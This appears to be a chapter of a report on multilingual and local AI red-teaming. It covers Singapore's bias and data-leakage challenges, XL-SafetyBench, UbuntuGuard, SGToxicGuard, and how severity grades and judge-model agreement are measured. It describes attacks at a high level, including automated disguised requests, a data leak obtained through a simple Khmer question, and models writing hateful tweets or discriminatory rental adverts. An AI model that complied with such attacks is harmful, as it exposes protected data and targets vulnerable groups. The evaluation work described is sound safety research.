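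Hong Kong also protects a poem for 50 years after its author's death, so judging the replies for residents of Hong Kong would not have fixed the prompt. Britain's term is 70 years, so the poem remains in copyright there until the end of 2035. The same reply could therefore help a user infringe copyright in London but be acceptable in Toronto.

This limits the known-answer property that makes transliteration and misspelling easy to automate. A program that translates a prompt also copies its "harmful" label, but the label stays correct only if the harm doesn't depend on the place. The language doesn't identify the place, since people speak Cantonese in Guangzhou, Hong Kong and Vancouver, which have different laws. The tester has to specify the user's location and the date.

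The details of the request also matter. A student who hands in Eliot's lines as her own work is plagiarising even if the copyright has expired, and the joint test's criteria list plagiarism as an example of a violation. A grader who checked only the copyright term could therefore wrongly clear a reply that helped her.

### Singapore's challenge of 2024

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran its challenge with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises evaluations of AI systems. In November 2024, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies took part in person in Singapore. They came from nine countries: China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online.

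The experts had listed stereotypes in two online workshops the month before. IMDA gave them nine categories, based on a benchmark of social bias in American English, and asked for at least ten examples in English and in their own languages. The experts from each country then voted for the categories that concerned them most. The final test had four general categories (gender; geography and national identity; race, religion and ethnicity; socio-economic status) and a fifth for anything specific to one country.

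The American benchmark already includes the special categories for South Korea and Vietnam, which were physical appearance and age, although the Vietnamese experts were worried about bias against the young. Caste, from India, was new, and so was geography within a country. Otherwise the experts mainly supplied the content under each heading, such as which regions have a reputation for stinginess or what Thais call children from poor families. A standard taxonomy can therefore have the right heading but lack the examples that a tester in Hanoi or Bangkok would need.

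Participants tested four models, all now long out of date: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 and SEA-LION, which AI Singapore built for Southeast Asian languages. Participants in each country got three of them under code names. IMDA told participants to write like ordinary users, not hackers, and allowed at most three prompts per attempt. A success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two and one point if it took three.

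Participants flagged biased replies and gave their reasons, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected each flag. In November each country had one annotator for its own language, while IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English replies. The table gives the November results.

| Category | English: replies flagged | English: share accepted | Regional languages: replies flagged | Regional languages: share accepted |
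|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 218 | 47.2% | 352 | 69.6% |
| Geography and national identity | 180 | 48.9% | 330 | 64.8% |
| Race, religion and ethnicity | 207 | 55.6% | 298 | 63.8% |
| Socio-economic status | 145 | 46.2% | 281 | 66.2% |
| Specific to a country | 79 | 44.3% | 119 | 77.3% |
| All | 829 | 49.2% | 1,380 | 67.2% |

IMDA's "success rate" is the share of participants' flagged replies that annotators accepted. In the December round, annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104 flags, or 61%. The rate measures how often annotators agreed with participants and does not estimate how often the models were biased. Someone who sent 40 prompts and flagged two replies would have a rate of 100% if the annotator agreed both times.

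Of the 1,335 replies that annotators accepted in November, 69.4% came from the regional-language exercise. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the participants' language skills affected the result. It notes relatively high rates for Korean, Malay, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, with Mandarin and Hindi as the exceptions.

The rules of the exercise are another reason for caution. IMDA asked participants to type the same prompt in English and in their own language, and told them a prompt that failed only in their own language would count as a success. Participants were therefore looking for this kind of result. The paired prompts could have supported a fair comparison between languages, but the published figures are totals.

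The graders may also explain part of the gap. In the category for country-specific stereotypes, annotators accepted the smallest share of flags in English and the largest in the regional languages. The gap was narrowest for race, religion and ethnicity, the subjects that Singapore's experts had ranked highest. IMDA's staff may have recognised the stereotypes they knew from home and missed some of the others. The prompts differed between the exercises, so the data can't confirm this. If this is right, the challenge provides some evidence that graders need local knowledge even for English text.

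A single prompt was enough for 86.1% of the successes, partly because the scoring rewarded brevity. Prompts that asked for a flattering stereotype, such as which region has the best-looking people, worked particularly well. Some of these prompts forced the model to choose between groups, and IMDA suspects that models may have picked whichever group came first. A program could easily check this by sending each prompt again with the groups in reverse order.

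The challenge had no automated attacker, so it shows that people found these failures easily, but not that a program would have missed them. When one prompt is usually enough, a program's ability to keep trying helps little, and the result depends on knowing what to ask and noticing the stereotype in the answer. A fair comparison would give a program the same headings, models and limit of three prompts. Annotators from each country would then judge the replies flagged by the program and by the participants, mixed together, without knowing which were which. IMDA already has the human data for this comparison, and it is exploring ways to automate its testing because it found human red teaming and annotation very resource-intensive.

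### Data leakage in 2026

The next challenge was about data leaks, which need less local judgement. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. Each of the seven tasks had a flag, a hidden item that proved success when captured, so, as on Crucible, nobody had to decide whether a reply was harmful.

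IMDA reports that one participant needed about 65 minutes and 58 techniques to get the data out of an app in English, but got it immediately with one simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. This is a single case, and IMDA also found that the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. If the participant tried English first, that practice may also have helped with the Khmer attempt.

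Leaking a secret is harmful in any country, so this harm does not depend on the place, even though it appeared in a local language. A program that translated its attempts into Khmer could probably have found the weakness too. IMDA plans to publish its detailed findings later in 2026.

### Tests that models wrote

In *XL-SafetyBench*, published in May 2026, Choi and colleagues divided the work in nearly the opposite way. Models proposed the local harms and native speakers chose among them. For each harm, a model wrote 16 requests in the country's language, a second model kept the best four and two native speakers selected three of those. An automated attacker then disguised each request, tried it on three models and kept one successful version per model. Each country had 50 harms, half of them the same in every country, which produced 450 attacks per country.

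Another part of the test has 100 everyday requests per country, each with a local problem hidden as a minor detail. In a request from Türkiye, for example, the user plans to throw away bread, which is disrespectful there. The model passes if it points out the problem. The table shows results, averaged over ten countries, for eight of the ten leading models that Choi and colleagues tested. Newer flagship models have since replaced most of them.

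| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Hidden problems recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the most hidden problems, but 43% of the attacks on it still succeeded. Detailed knowledge of a country evidently doesn't make a model refuse, and could even make its help with a local fraud more useful. Across all ten models, those that resisted attacks also tended to recognise more problems (the correlation between attack success and recognition was −0.74). Among the seven models with private weights, the correlation was only −0.27, which could easily be chance.

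The researchers kept only versions of the attacks that had already worked on one of three other models, which raises the attack rates and may raise them more for some models than for others.

Three quarters of the everyday requests concern customs such as gifts, food, mourning and forms of address, and the rest concern local law. A low score may therefore reflect ignorance of etiquette more than dangerous behaviour, so it is a poor measure of local harm in the narrower sense.

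Some failures come from the language rather than from ignorance of the place. For the non-European languages, models recognised more of the problems when the requests were in English. Models built for a particular country did no better. Choi and colleagues tested 27 of them, and most recognised fewer than 15% of the hidden problems for the country they were built for. Several recognised none.

XL-SafetyBench is one of the few studies of local harm with an automated attacker, and it shows that a largely automated process can write country-specific attacks that work. Because it had no human attackers, it can't show whether residents would have found failures that the process missed. Singapore's challenge likewise can't show which failures a program would have missed.

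### What the African experts wrote

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from an earlier Google project, the Amplify Initiative. For that project, 155 experts from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, wrote 8,091 questions meant to expose failures. *UbuntuGuard* used some of the English questions and relied on models for nearly everything else.

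GPT-5 received each question, with its country and topic, and wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond there. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot follows the rules and one in which it breaks at least one of them. Google Translate translated the rules and conversations into African languages. Automatic checks on the English text mainly covered its form, such as the number of rules. Four volunteers, one each for Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa, read 20 translated examples each, and the researchers used the volunteers' judgements to set a cut-off for an automatic translation score. The researchers dropped Tumbuka because its translations scored close to zero, which left 2,307 test examples in ten languages.

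The experts therefore chose what to ask about, but GPT-5 wrote the rules for grading the answers. A Ghanaian nurse who wrote a question about childbirth had no say in what counted as a harmful answer. The rules may well be sensible, but their account of Ghanaian norms comes from GPT-5's output.

The test asks a guardrail to find the conversations that break a rule. Its score, F1, combines *P*, the share of the guardrail's alarms that are correct, with *R*, the share of violations that it catches:

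$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives scores out of 100 for five guardrails and one general-purpose model, DeepSeek 3.1.

| Model | Everything in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Everything in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
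| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

NeMoGuard, Llama Guard 3 and CultureGuard classify by their own fixed categories, which puts them at a disadvantage when the correct label depends on a specific written rule. The other models can apply rules that a user supplies, and they did so almost without error in English. Their scores fell by 12 to 15 points when only the conversation was in an African language, and fell further when the rules were too.

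These results are good evidence that guardrails work worse in African languages, although translation errors may account for some of the drop. They are much weaker evidence that models fail to recognise African harms, because the best models handled the same situations very well once someone had written the rule down in English. English error rates were higher for politics (6.5%) and for culture and religion (6.3%) than for education (5.3%). Abdullahi and colleagues attribute this to a need for local knowledge, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that explanation.

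The study also doesn't test what the experts contributed. A follow-up could have GPT-5 write questions for the same countries and topics, put them through the same process, and ask African experts which set raised problems that mattered more. If they saw no difference, experts could focus mainly on checking the rules rather than writing the questions.

### Hate speech in Singapore's languages

None of this tests Singlish, the language of the rental request. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Toxicity Red-Teaming* with a dataset called SGToxicGuard. They took hateful statements from existing collections, including a Singaporean one with local slurs and target groups. They then had six small models reply to each statement, fill in a blank that replaced a group's name, or rewrite the statement as an engaging tweet. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models, also judged whether the replies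 and tweets were hateful.

The fill-in-the-blank task produced the widest gaps between languages. Mistral 7B, for instance, named a vulnerable group in 18.4% of the English statements and 98.9% of the Singlish ones. The tweet task is closer to the rental request, because the model has to write something a user could publish. The table shows how often each model wrote a hateful tweet when its prompt contained no examples.

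| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 10.2% | 17.6% | 23.3% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| SeaLLM | 9.4% | 59.6% | 42.8% | 39.0% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 57.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36.3% | 4.6% | 9.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.2% | 54.3% | 75.3% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.5% | 32.2% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 45.0% |

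On average, the models wrote hateful tweets 11% of the time in English and 43% in Singlish. The gap is large for two varieties that share most of their vocabulary, and it at first appears to contradict Xu's finding that dialect hardly matters.

However, the comparison seems to vary both the language and the content. Hu and colleagues describe the Singaporean statements as parallel across Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, but not English, and the English set seems to come largely from an older general collection. The models may have been less safe in Singlish, or they may have failed to recognise insults aimed at Singaporean groups. Only the second explanation concerns local harm. Testing the models on the same Singaporean statements in standard English would separate the two explanations.

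The rates also depend heavily on the prompt, so a single number for safety in Singlish would hide most of the variation. When Hu and colleagues added two examples of hateful tweets to the prompt, GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 32.2% to 0.4% in Singlish but doubled from 15.6% to 31.1% in Malay. When the task was to reply to a hateful statement and the prompt had no examples, the model's rate stayed below 0.4% in every language.

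SEA-LION and SeaLLM, the two models adapted to Southeast Asian languages, were not consistently safer than the others. SeaLLM had the highest Singlish rate of all the models. XL-SafetyBench reported similar results for country-specific models.

SGToxicGuard gives every model a fixed set of statements that are already hateful, so it involves no human or automated attacker. It shows how models treat known local insults, but not whether humans or automated attackers would be better at finding new ones.

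### Whom the local experts represent

Local experts know some parts of a country better than others. Singapore's challenge had about six people per country, and India's team tested only English and Hindi. Singapore's team tested English and Malay in November, although Chinese and Tamil are also official languages there. The challenge included Tamil only in its online round. IMDA acknowledges that such a small group may not fully represent a country's cultures and languages.

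The vote on priorities also left gaps. No country's experts put disability or sexual orientation among their main concerns, so neither became a category, even though the Indonesian experts had mentioned prejudice against gay people. Participants could raise these subjects under the open heading, but nothing encouraged them to. Chinese participants ranked religion low, and the test then produced few findings about religion in China. Members of a religious minority might have voted differently. The argument about incomplete taxonomies also applies to local lists, because a vote tends to favour the majority's concerns.

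Experts from the same country also disagree. In November, annotators rejected or disputed about 40% of the replies that participants had flagged. One flagged reply suggested cities in Bihar, an Indian state, to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. The participant thought the reply lacked regional inclusivity, but IMDA points out that many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

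How a study resolves such disagreements affects which harms it keeps. Choi and colleagues discarded any candidate that either of their two native speakers considered invalid. This sensibly keeps out harms that a model made up, but it can also remove a harm that only one of the two speakers has experienced. Weidinger and colleagues found that raters from the targeted group objected more often to mere allusions, so the rule may mainly remove subtle harms to minorities. Every annotator in XL-SafetyBench had at least a bachelor's degree, which Choi and colleagues name as a limitation.

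Recruiting more people helps only in part. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, supported a competition in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks for its *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*. The final collection contains 4,216 of them, about a tenth, after checks removed invalid entries and near-duplicates. People in a crowd evidently repeat one another, as attacking programs do. According to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026), the organisers had invited data scientists, who are not representative of the continent's population.

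The most useful local expert on the rental advertisement may be someone from the excluded group who has just spent a month looking for a room, rather than a linguist or a lawyer. That person would probably recognise a condition about cooking at once. Six Singaporean academics who own their homes could know the language and the law perfectly well and never have come across one.

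## What a severity grade measures

Someone who has just spent a month looking for a room would probably rate the condition about cooking as more severe than a homeowner would. Many tests combine this severity rating with three other judgements in a single score.

### Four questions in one score

A grader can ask whether the model refused, whether it did what the user asked, whether the output could cause harm, and how much harm it could do and to whom. The answer to one question doesn't always predict the answers to the others. The table shows grades for four invented replies to the landlord who wants an advertisement that turns away one ethnic group.

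| Reply | Refused? | Did what he asked? | Could cause harm? | How much, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines and explains the law | Yes | No | No | None |
| Agrees, but writes an ordinary advertisement | No | No | No | None |
| Apologises and declines, then adds an advertisement with the cooking condition | In words only | Yes | Yes | Fewer rooms for the group, and perhaps humiliation |
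| Agrees and writes the same advertisement | No | Yes | Yes | The same |

Keyword matching would count the ordinary advertisement as a successful attack. It would also miss the advertisement that follows an apology, although that advertisement does as much harm as the one without an apology. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusing harmful requests, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

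The last column is the hardest to fill in. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (2021), Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 52 people, most of them specialists in content moderation and policy, and had them sort 20 kinds of content by severity. From their reasons, the researchers distinguished physical, emotional, relational and financial harm. They also found eight dimensions that make a harm more or less severe, including intent, scale, urgency and the vulnerability of the people affected.

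The advertisement causes no physical injury. It could force a tenant to take a more expensive room, and the emotional harm could range from annoyance to lasting distress. One advertisement affects few people, but the same model could write thousands. A newcomer with no savings has more to lose than someone who can stay with relatives. A grader who gives the advertisement 3 out of 4 has somehow weighed all of this, and another grader could reach the same grade by different reasoning.

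The question "how harmful is this?" also doesn't specify whose harm counts. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, asked raters how harmful they found each image and, separately, how harmful others would find it. If asked these questions about the advertisement, a Singaporean homeowner could reasonably answer "not at all" to the first and "very" to the second.

### Eight evaluators and one set of replies

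Red-teaming papers rarely explain which of these questions their scores answer. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Another 23 took a definition from earlier work, and 18 left it to the model that scored the outputs, with some overlap. The borrowed definitions also differ. For example, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, AdvBench treats harm as a breach of a model's safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a standard list of categories.

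Wan and colleagues tested how much this matters by sending all 520 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using two attacks. One adds a computer-generated string of characters to each request, and the other alters the model internally so that it rarely refuses. The first author labelled all 1,040 replies to the first attack and counted 48 as harmful (4.6%). Eight evaluators from the reviewed papers, four of them GPT-4o with different instructions, then scored the same replies.

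| Evaluator | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Keyword matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
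| GPT-4o, safe or unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

All eight evaluators agreed that 918 replies were harmless and 10 were harmful. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator considered harmful. Agreement across all the replies therefore overstates how similarly the evaluators judge the difficult ones.

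The evaluators disagree partly because they judge different things. Keyword matching detects only refusals. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the output is a clear instance of what the user requested, and Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text is unsafe. Under the instructions for the 0–10 scale, a single grade covers both following the user's instructions and being harmless, although a good refusal is harmless without following the instructions. The human annotator's criterion depended on the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply counted if it offered steps, even ones that wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, it had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

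Other disagreements are plain mistakes. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them contained refusal phrases. Most of these were answers to requests about bombs or weapons. The evaluator scores the reply without the request, and it evidently flagged these replies because of their subject.

The choice of evaluator can change a conclusion. Llama 2 was more vulnerable than Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier, but OpenAI Moderation gave the opposite result. The human labels showed no clear difference (p = 0.66). A large difference is less likely to depend on the evaluator. All eight evaluators gave the attack that alters the model a far higher success rate, between 66% and 97%.

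### Equal rates with different verdicts

When a score of 3 or more counted as harmful, the 1–5 judge flagged 48 of the 1,040 replies. The annotator also flagged 48, but only 32 of the replies were the same. The judge missed the annotator's other 16 and flagged 16 different ones.

Cohen's kappa shows this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

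The judge and the annotator agreed on 32 harmful and 976 harmless replies, so *p*ₒ is 1,008/1,040, or 0.969. Two raters who each labelled 48 replies harmful at random would agree on 0.912 of the replies on average, because both would label most replies harmless. Kappa is therefore (0.969 − 0.912)/(1 − 0.912), or about 0.65. The raw agreement of 97% is only slightly higher than the 95% that a program would reach by labelling every reply harmless, and that program would have a kappa of 0.

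This judge was good enough for estimating the overall rate, but a developer who used its verdicts to decide which replies to fix would have worked on 16 that the annotator thought harmless and missed 16 harmful ones. One likely reason for these errors is that the judge's instructions included the reply but not the request, and a fake review can look like an ordinary one to someone who doesn't know why the user wanted it.

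The cutoff also affects the results. Some papers count only the top score as a success. When Wan and colleagues applied that rule to the same 1–5 scores, the success rate fell from 4.6% to 1.3% and kappa fell to 0.31. On the 0–10 scale, the success rate varied only from 5.6% to 6.2% across cutoffs, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10, so the judge was in practice giving a yes-or-no answer.

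The exact figures may not apply to current systems. All the requests were in English and came from one collection, the two target models date from 2023 and 2024, and the judge was GPT-4o. Only one person labelled the replies, so kappa measures agreement with that person, and another reader might have labelled some replies differently. Wan and colleagues also note that an annotator who can program may be able to tell whether code works but not whether a claim about an unfamiliar country is false. A better judge model would probably make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to choose its question and cutoff.

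### Why averaging grades can mislead

An attack success rate does not measure severity. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests, and readers grade the replies from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severe).

| Grade | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |

Both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, but Model A produced ten moderately bad replies, while Model B produced seven slightly bad ones and three of the worst kind. Most developers would want to know about this difference.

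Averaging severity grades can rank models wrongly because the grades form an ordinal scale, on which the order of the grades has a meaning but the distances between them may not. An average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. On that assumption, the harmful replies average 2.0 for Model A and 1.9 for Model B, so Model A looks slightly worse. If each grade is instead twice as bad as the one below it, so that the grades are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, the averages become 2.0 and 3.1, and Model B is clearly worse.

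Reporting the share of replies at or above each grade is safer. If one model's share is higher at every cutoff, that model is worse under any scoring that gives higher grades more weight. In the table, Model A has more replies at grade 2 or above (10% against 3%), but Model B has more at grade 4 (3% against none). To say which model is worse, we must first decide how many moderate harms equal a severe one.

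There is some evidence that people don't see the steps as equal. In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content. Participants rated how upsetting each type was on a five-point scale. They also chose any amount as a fine for the person who posted it, and any amount for Facebook to spend on removing it immediately. The researchers rescaled the amounts so they could be compared across people and currencies.

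On the five-point scale, Americans gave the worst type, images of child exploitation, an average rating of 4.68. They gave the mildest, clickbait and similar tricks, 2.48. The ratio between the two was about 1.9, but it was almost 15 when severity was measured in money. In all eight countries, the amounts of money rose increasingly steeply towards the top of the ranking, while the five-point ratings rose roughly in a straight line.

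Neither ratio is the true one. The figure of 1.9 depends on numbering the scale from 1 to 5, and the same answers numbered from 0 to 4 would give about 2.5. People may also find something only somewhat more upsetting and still want a much larger fine for it. But the comparison shows that a short scale can give similar grades to harms that people consider very far apart. RabakBench, the safety test for Singapore, has only two levels of severity, so it can distinguish even less between harms.

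### Agreement on grades

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, so a reader's 4 and a judge model's 3 count against them as much as a 4 and a 0. Weighted kappa gives larger penalties for larger gaps:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here *o*ᵢⱼ is the share of replies that one rater grades *i* and the other grades *j*, *e*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the penalty, which is 0 when the grades match. The penalty is usually the distance between the grades or the square of that distance.

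Suppose two raters grade 100 replies as 0, 1 or 2. Each gives 40 zeros, 20 ones and 40 twos, and they agree on 80 replies. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 however far apart their grades are on the other 20. With squared penalties, weighted kappa is 0.88 if those 20 pairs of grades all differ by one step and 0.50 if they all differ by two. With linear penalties, the values are 0.79 and 0.58.

Weighted kappa is therefore the better measure for severity, but its penalties again assume that the steps between grades are equal. They also treat overgrading and undergrading alike. A judge model that always grades severe outputs one step too low gets only a mild penalty, although it would make every model it graded look safer. A team that most wants to avoid missing the worst outputs should also report how many of the outputs the readers graded 4 were graded lower by the judge.

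### Differences between countries and groups

Kappa measures how far two raters agree, but not why they differ. They may differ because people from different places have different priorities. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, no two countries ranked the 66 types of content in the same order. The largest gap between a type's highest and lowest rankings was 45 positions, for both depictions of self-injury and sexualised content about minors. For 18 types, the gap was at least 33 positions, half the length of the list.

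The rental advertisement is probably closest to the type of hate speech that calls for excluding a group. People in Brazil and the United States ranked this type as more severe than people in the other countries did. Dehumanising speech ranked higher in Vietnam and Indonesia than elsewhere. For each type, a single global severity scale would conflict with the rankings in some countries.

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that countries disagree much more than they agree seems too strong. Correlations between pairs of national rankings ranged from 0.63 to 0.89, so the rankings had a good deal in common. Only about 100 people per country rated each type, which makes small differences in rank unreliable and probably exaggerates the largest ones. The survey also used content categories from American platforms, so it could have missed local harms outside those categories.

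Countries agreed most about the best and worst content and least about the middle. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern within the United States. They had 100 people there rate 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and ratings varied most for prompts of medium to fairly high harm. Any scale with two ends will produce part of this pattern, because an item can average close to the top only if nearly everyone rates it there. Still, an advertisement that excludes people through a condition about cooking probably belongs in the middle, where it is hardest to predict other people's grades from one person's.

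Raters from different groups can judge the same conversation very differently. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a chatbot cheerfully went along with a remark about lynching. Among American raters, 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe. They gave a yes-or-no label, not a severity grade. The researchers chose the conversation to illustrate disagreement, so the typical gap is presumably smaller.

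Li and colleagues found that raters' backgrounds and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27.3%. The prompts ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, which increased their share, so raters would matter more for outputs of similar severity. Still, the results suggest that a panel with the right mix of ages and ethnic groups would capture only some of the disagreement, since people with the same background also differ.

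### When the same number means different things

Two groups can also use the same grade differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied ratings of AI-generated images from 0 to 4. They sorted the raters into groups by ethnicity, age and gender, and checked how often each score coincided with an "unsafe" verdict from a separate reference:

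$$\text{Precision}(s) = P(\text{reference says unsafe} \mid \text{score} = s)$$

If a group's higher scores reflect greater severity as the reference defines it, this probability should rise from each score to the next. The researchers used two references, one consisting of verdicts from trained raters who followed written guidelines and the other drawn from the rest of the crowd.

Latinx and East Asian groups showed the weakest link between higher scores and more serious violations, as judged by the guidelines. Among East Asian raters as a whole, a 3 did not reliably indicate a more serious violation than a 1. These raters separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did, so a yes-or-no test would have missed the difference. When the crowd's ratings were the reference, Black groups matched it least, both in the order of their scores and in separating safe images from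 unsafe ones.

Which raters look unreliable therefore depends on the reference. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgement may not capture severity as historically marginalised groups experience it, and that the guidelines may have covered those groups' concerns better. They warn against using the measure to exclude anyone. Their data aren't enough to explain why the groups differ, and results for images may not hold for text. But the study gives a reason not to simply average a Singaporean landlord's 2 with a rejected tenant's 4, which is that the two people may be measuring different things.

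### The value judgement in a grade

Some disagreements about severity are factual. A team could find out how many people read the advertisement, whether the law forbids it, and how long members of the excluded group usually take to find a room. A model with web search could find much of this information.

Two people who agree on all these facts can still grade the advertisement differently. One may consider an open refusal to rent to the group worse than a hint, because it insults everyone who reads it. The other may consider the hint worse, because it gets past the website's moderators and wastes the time of tenants who don't understand it. They disagree about how much an insult matters compared with wasting an afternoon or losing a room, and more data on the advertisement won't resolve that disagreement.

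The same problem arises between types of harm. One expert interviewed by Scheuerman and colleagues ranked physical harm above emotional harm because it is "most measurable and proximate". A harm that is easy to measure can be assessed with more confidence, but that is a poor reason to consider it more severe. In the study by Li and colleagues, prompts involving psychological or social harm also tended to get lower ratings than those involving direct physical danger. A panel with these priorities would probably give the rental advertisement a low grade.

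A team can't avoid the choice by taking a vote. Jiang and colleagues argue that the views of ordinary internet users should not be the gold standard, because people may not know what a harm does to its victims. For example, someone who has never heard of anorexia may see only a thin person in a picture.

### Whether a detailed rubric removes the judgement

A natural objection is that a rubric with a precise definition for each grade makes most of this unnecessary, because a grader only has to check which definition fits, and a judge model can do that.

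Rubrics seem to help. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed better with the annotator when it had written criteria, both on yes-or-no verdicts (a kappa of 0.81 with criteria and 0.76 without) and on scales (0.71 and 0.65). The gains are modest, and the instructions also differed in other ways, so the criteria may not explain all of them. A rubric made up of factual questions, such as whether a landlord could post the advertisement unchanged, should also reduce differences between graders caused by carelessness.

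Whoever writes the rubric makes the value judgement for everyone who uses it. *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately* (2026), a study of financial scams, classifies victims' losses under a rule that time spent on the scam doesn't count as a harm unless the victim explicitly described it as a hardship. This rule makes the results more consistent and may well be reasonable, but in a rubric for rental advertisements it would give no weight to most of the time that tenants waste.

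A standard can also be precise without being sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining undesirable behaviour as any reply that contains the word "hibiscus", which two graders could apply without ever disagreeing.

Most real rubrics also leave some interpretation to the grader. The annotator's guideline in the study by Wan and colleagues required that lower-severity content "plausibly cause harm", but a grader who doesn't know the local rental market may see no plausible harm in a landlord's rule about cooking. Even if the guideline mentioned cooking, landlords could use some other condition instead.

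A rubric is useful because it puts the value judgement in writing, where the people affected can read it and object. High agreement among its users doesn't show that the judgement is right. If a rubric gives every hinted exclusion a grade of 1, a person and a judge model that both follow it will have a kappa near 1, but that kappa won't reflect the view of a tenant who thinks the grade should be 4.

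## Human and machine graders compared across languages

A rubric can make a person and a judge model agree, but the judge may not apply it equally well in every language. The government AI institutes that ran the joint test with the Cantonese prompts also checked this. As Vij and colleagues describe, the institutes covered ten languages and translated more than 6,000 prompts. They sent these to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and had a third model judge whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then labelled the same replies.

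The judge's labels differed from the human ones in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was no higher than 5% in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. Swahili has much less text online than Japanese or French, so the judge's command of each language can't be the only reason the rates differ.

The languages are hard to compare, partly because they didn't all get the same prompts. The Farsi and Cantonese sets left out attempts to override a model's instructions, which caused the most disagreement in every language the institutes tested them in except English. The rates also seem to mix disagreement about whether a response was acceptable with disagreement about whether it was a refusal, which often has no bearing on harm. In French, the judge and the human agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases and disagreed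 mainly about what counted as a refusal.

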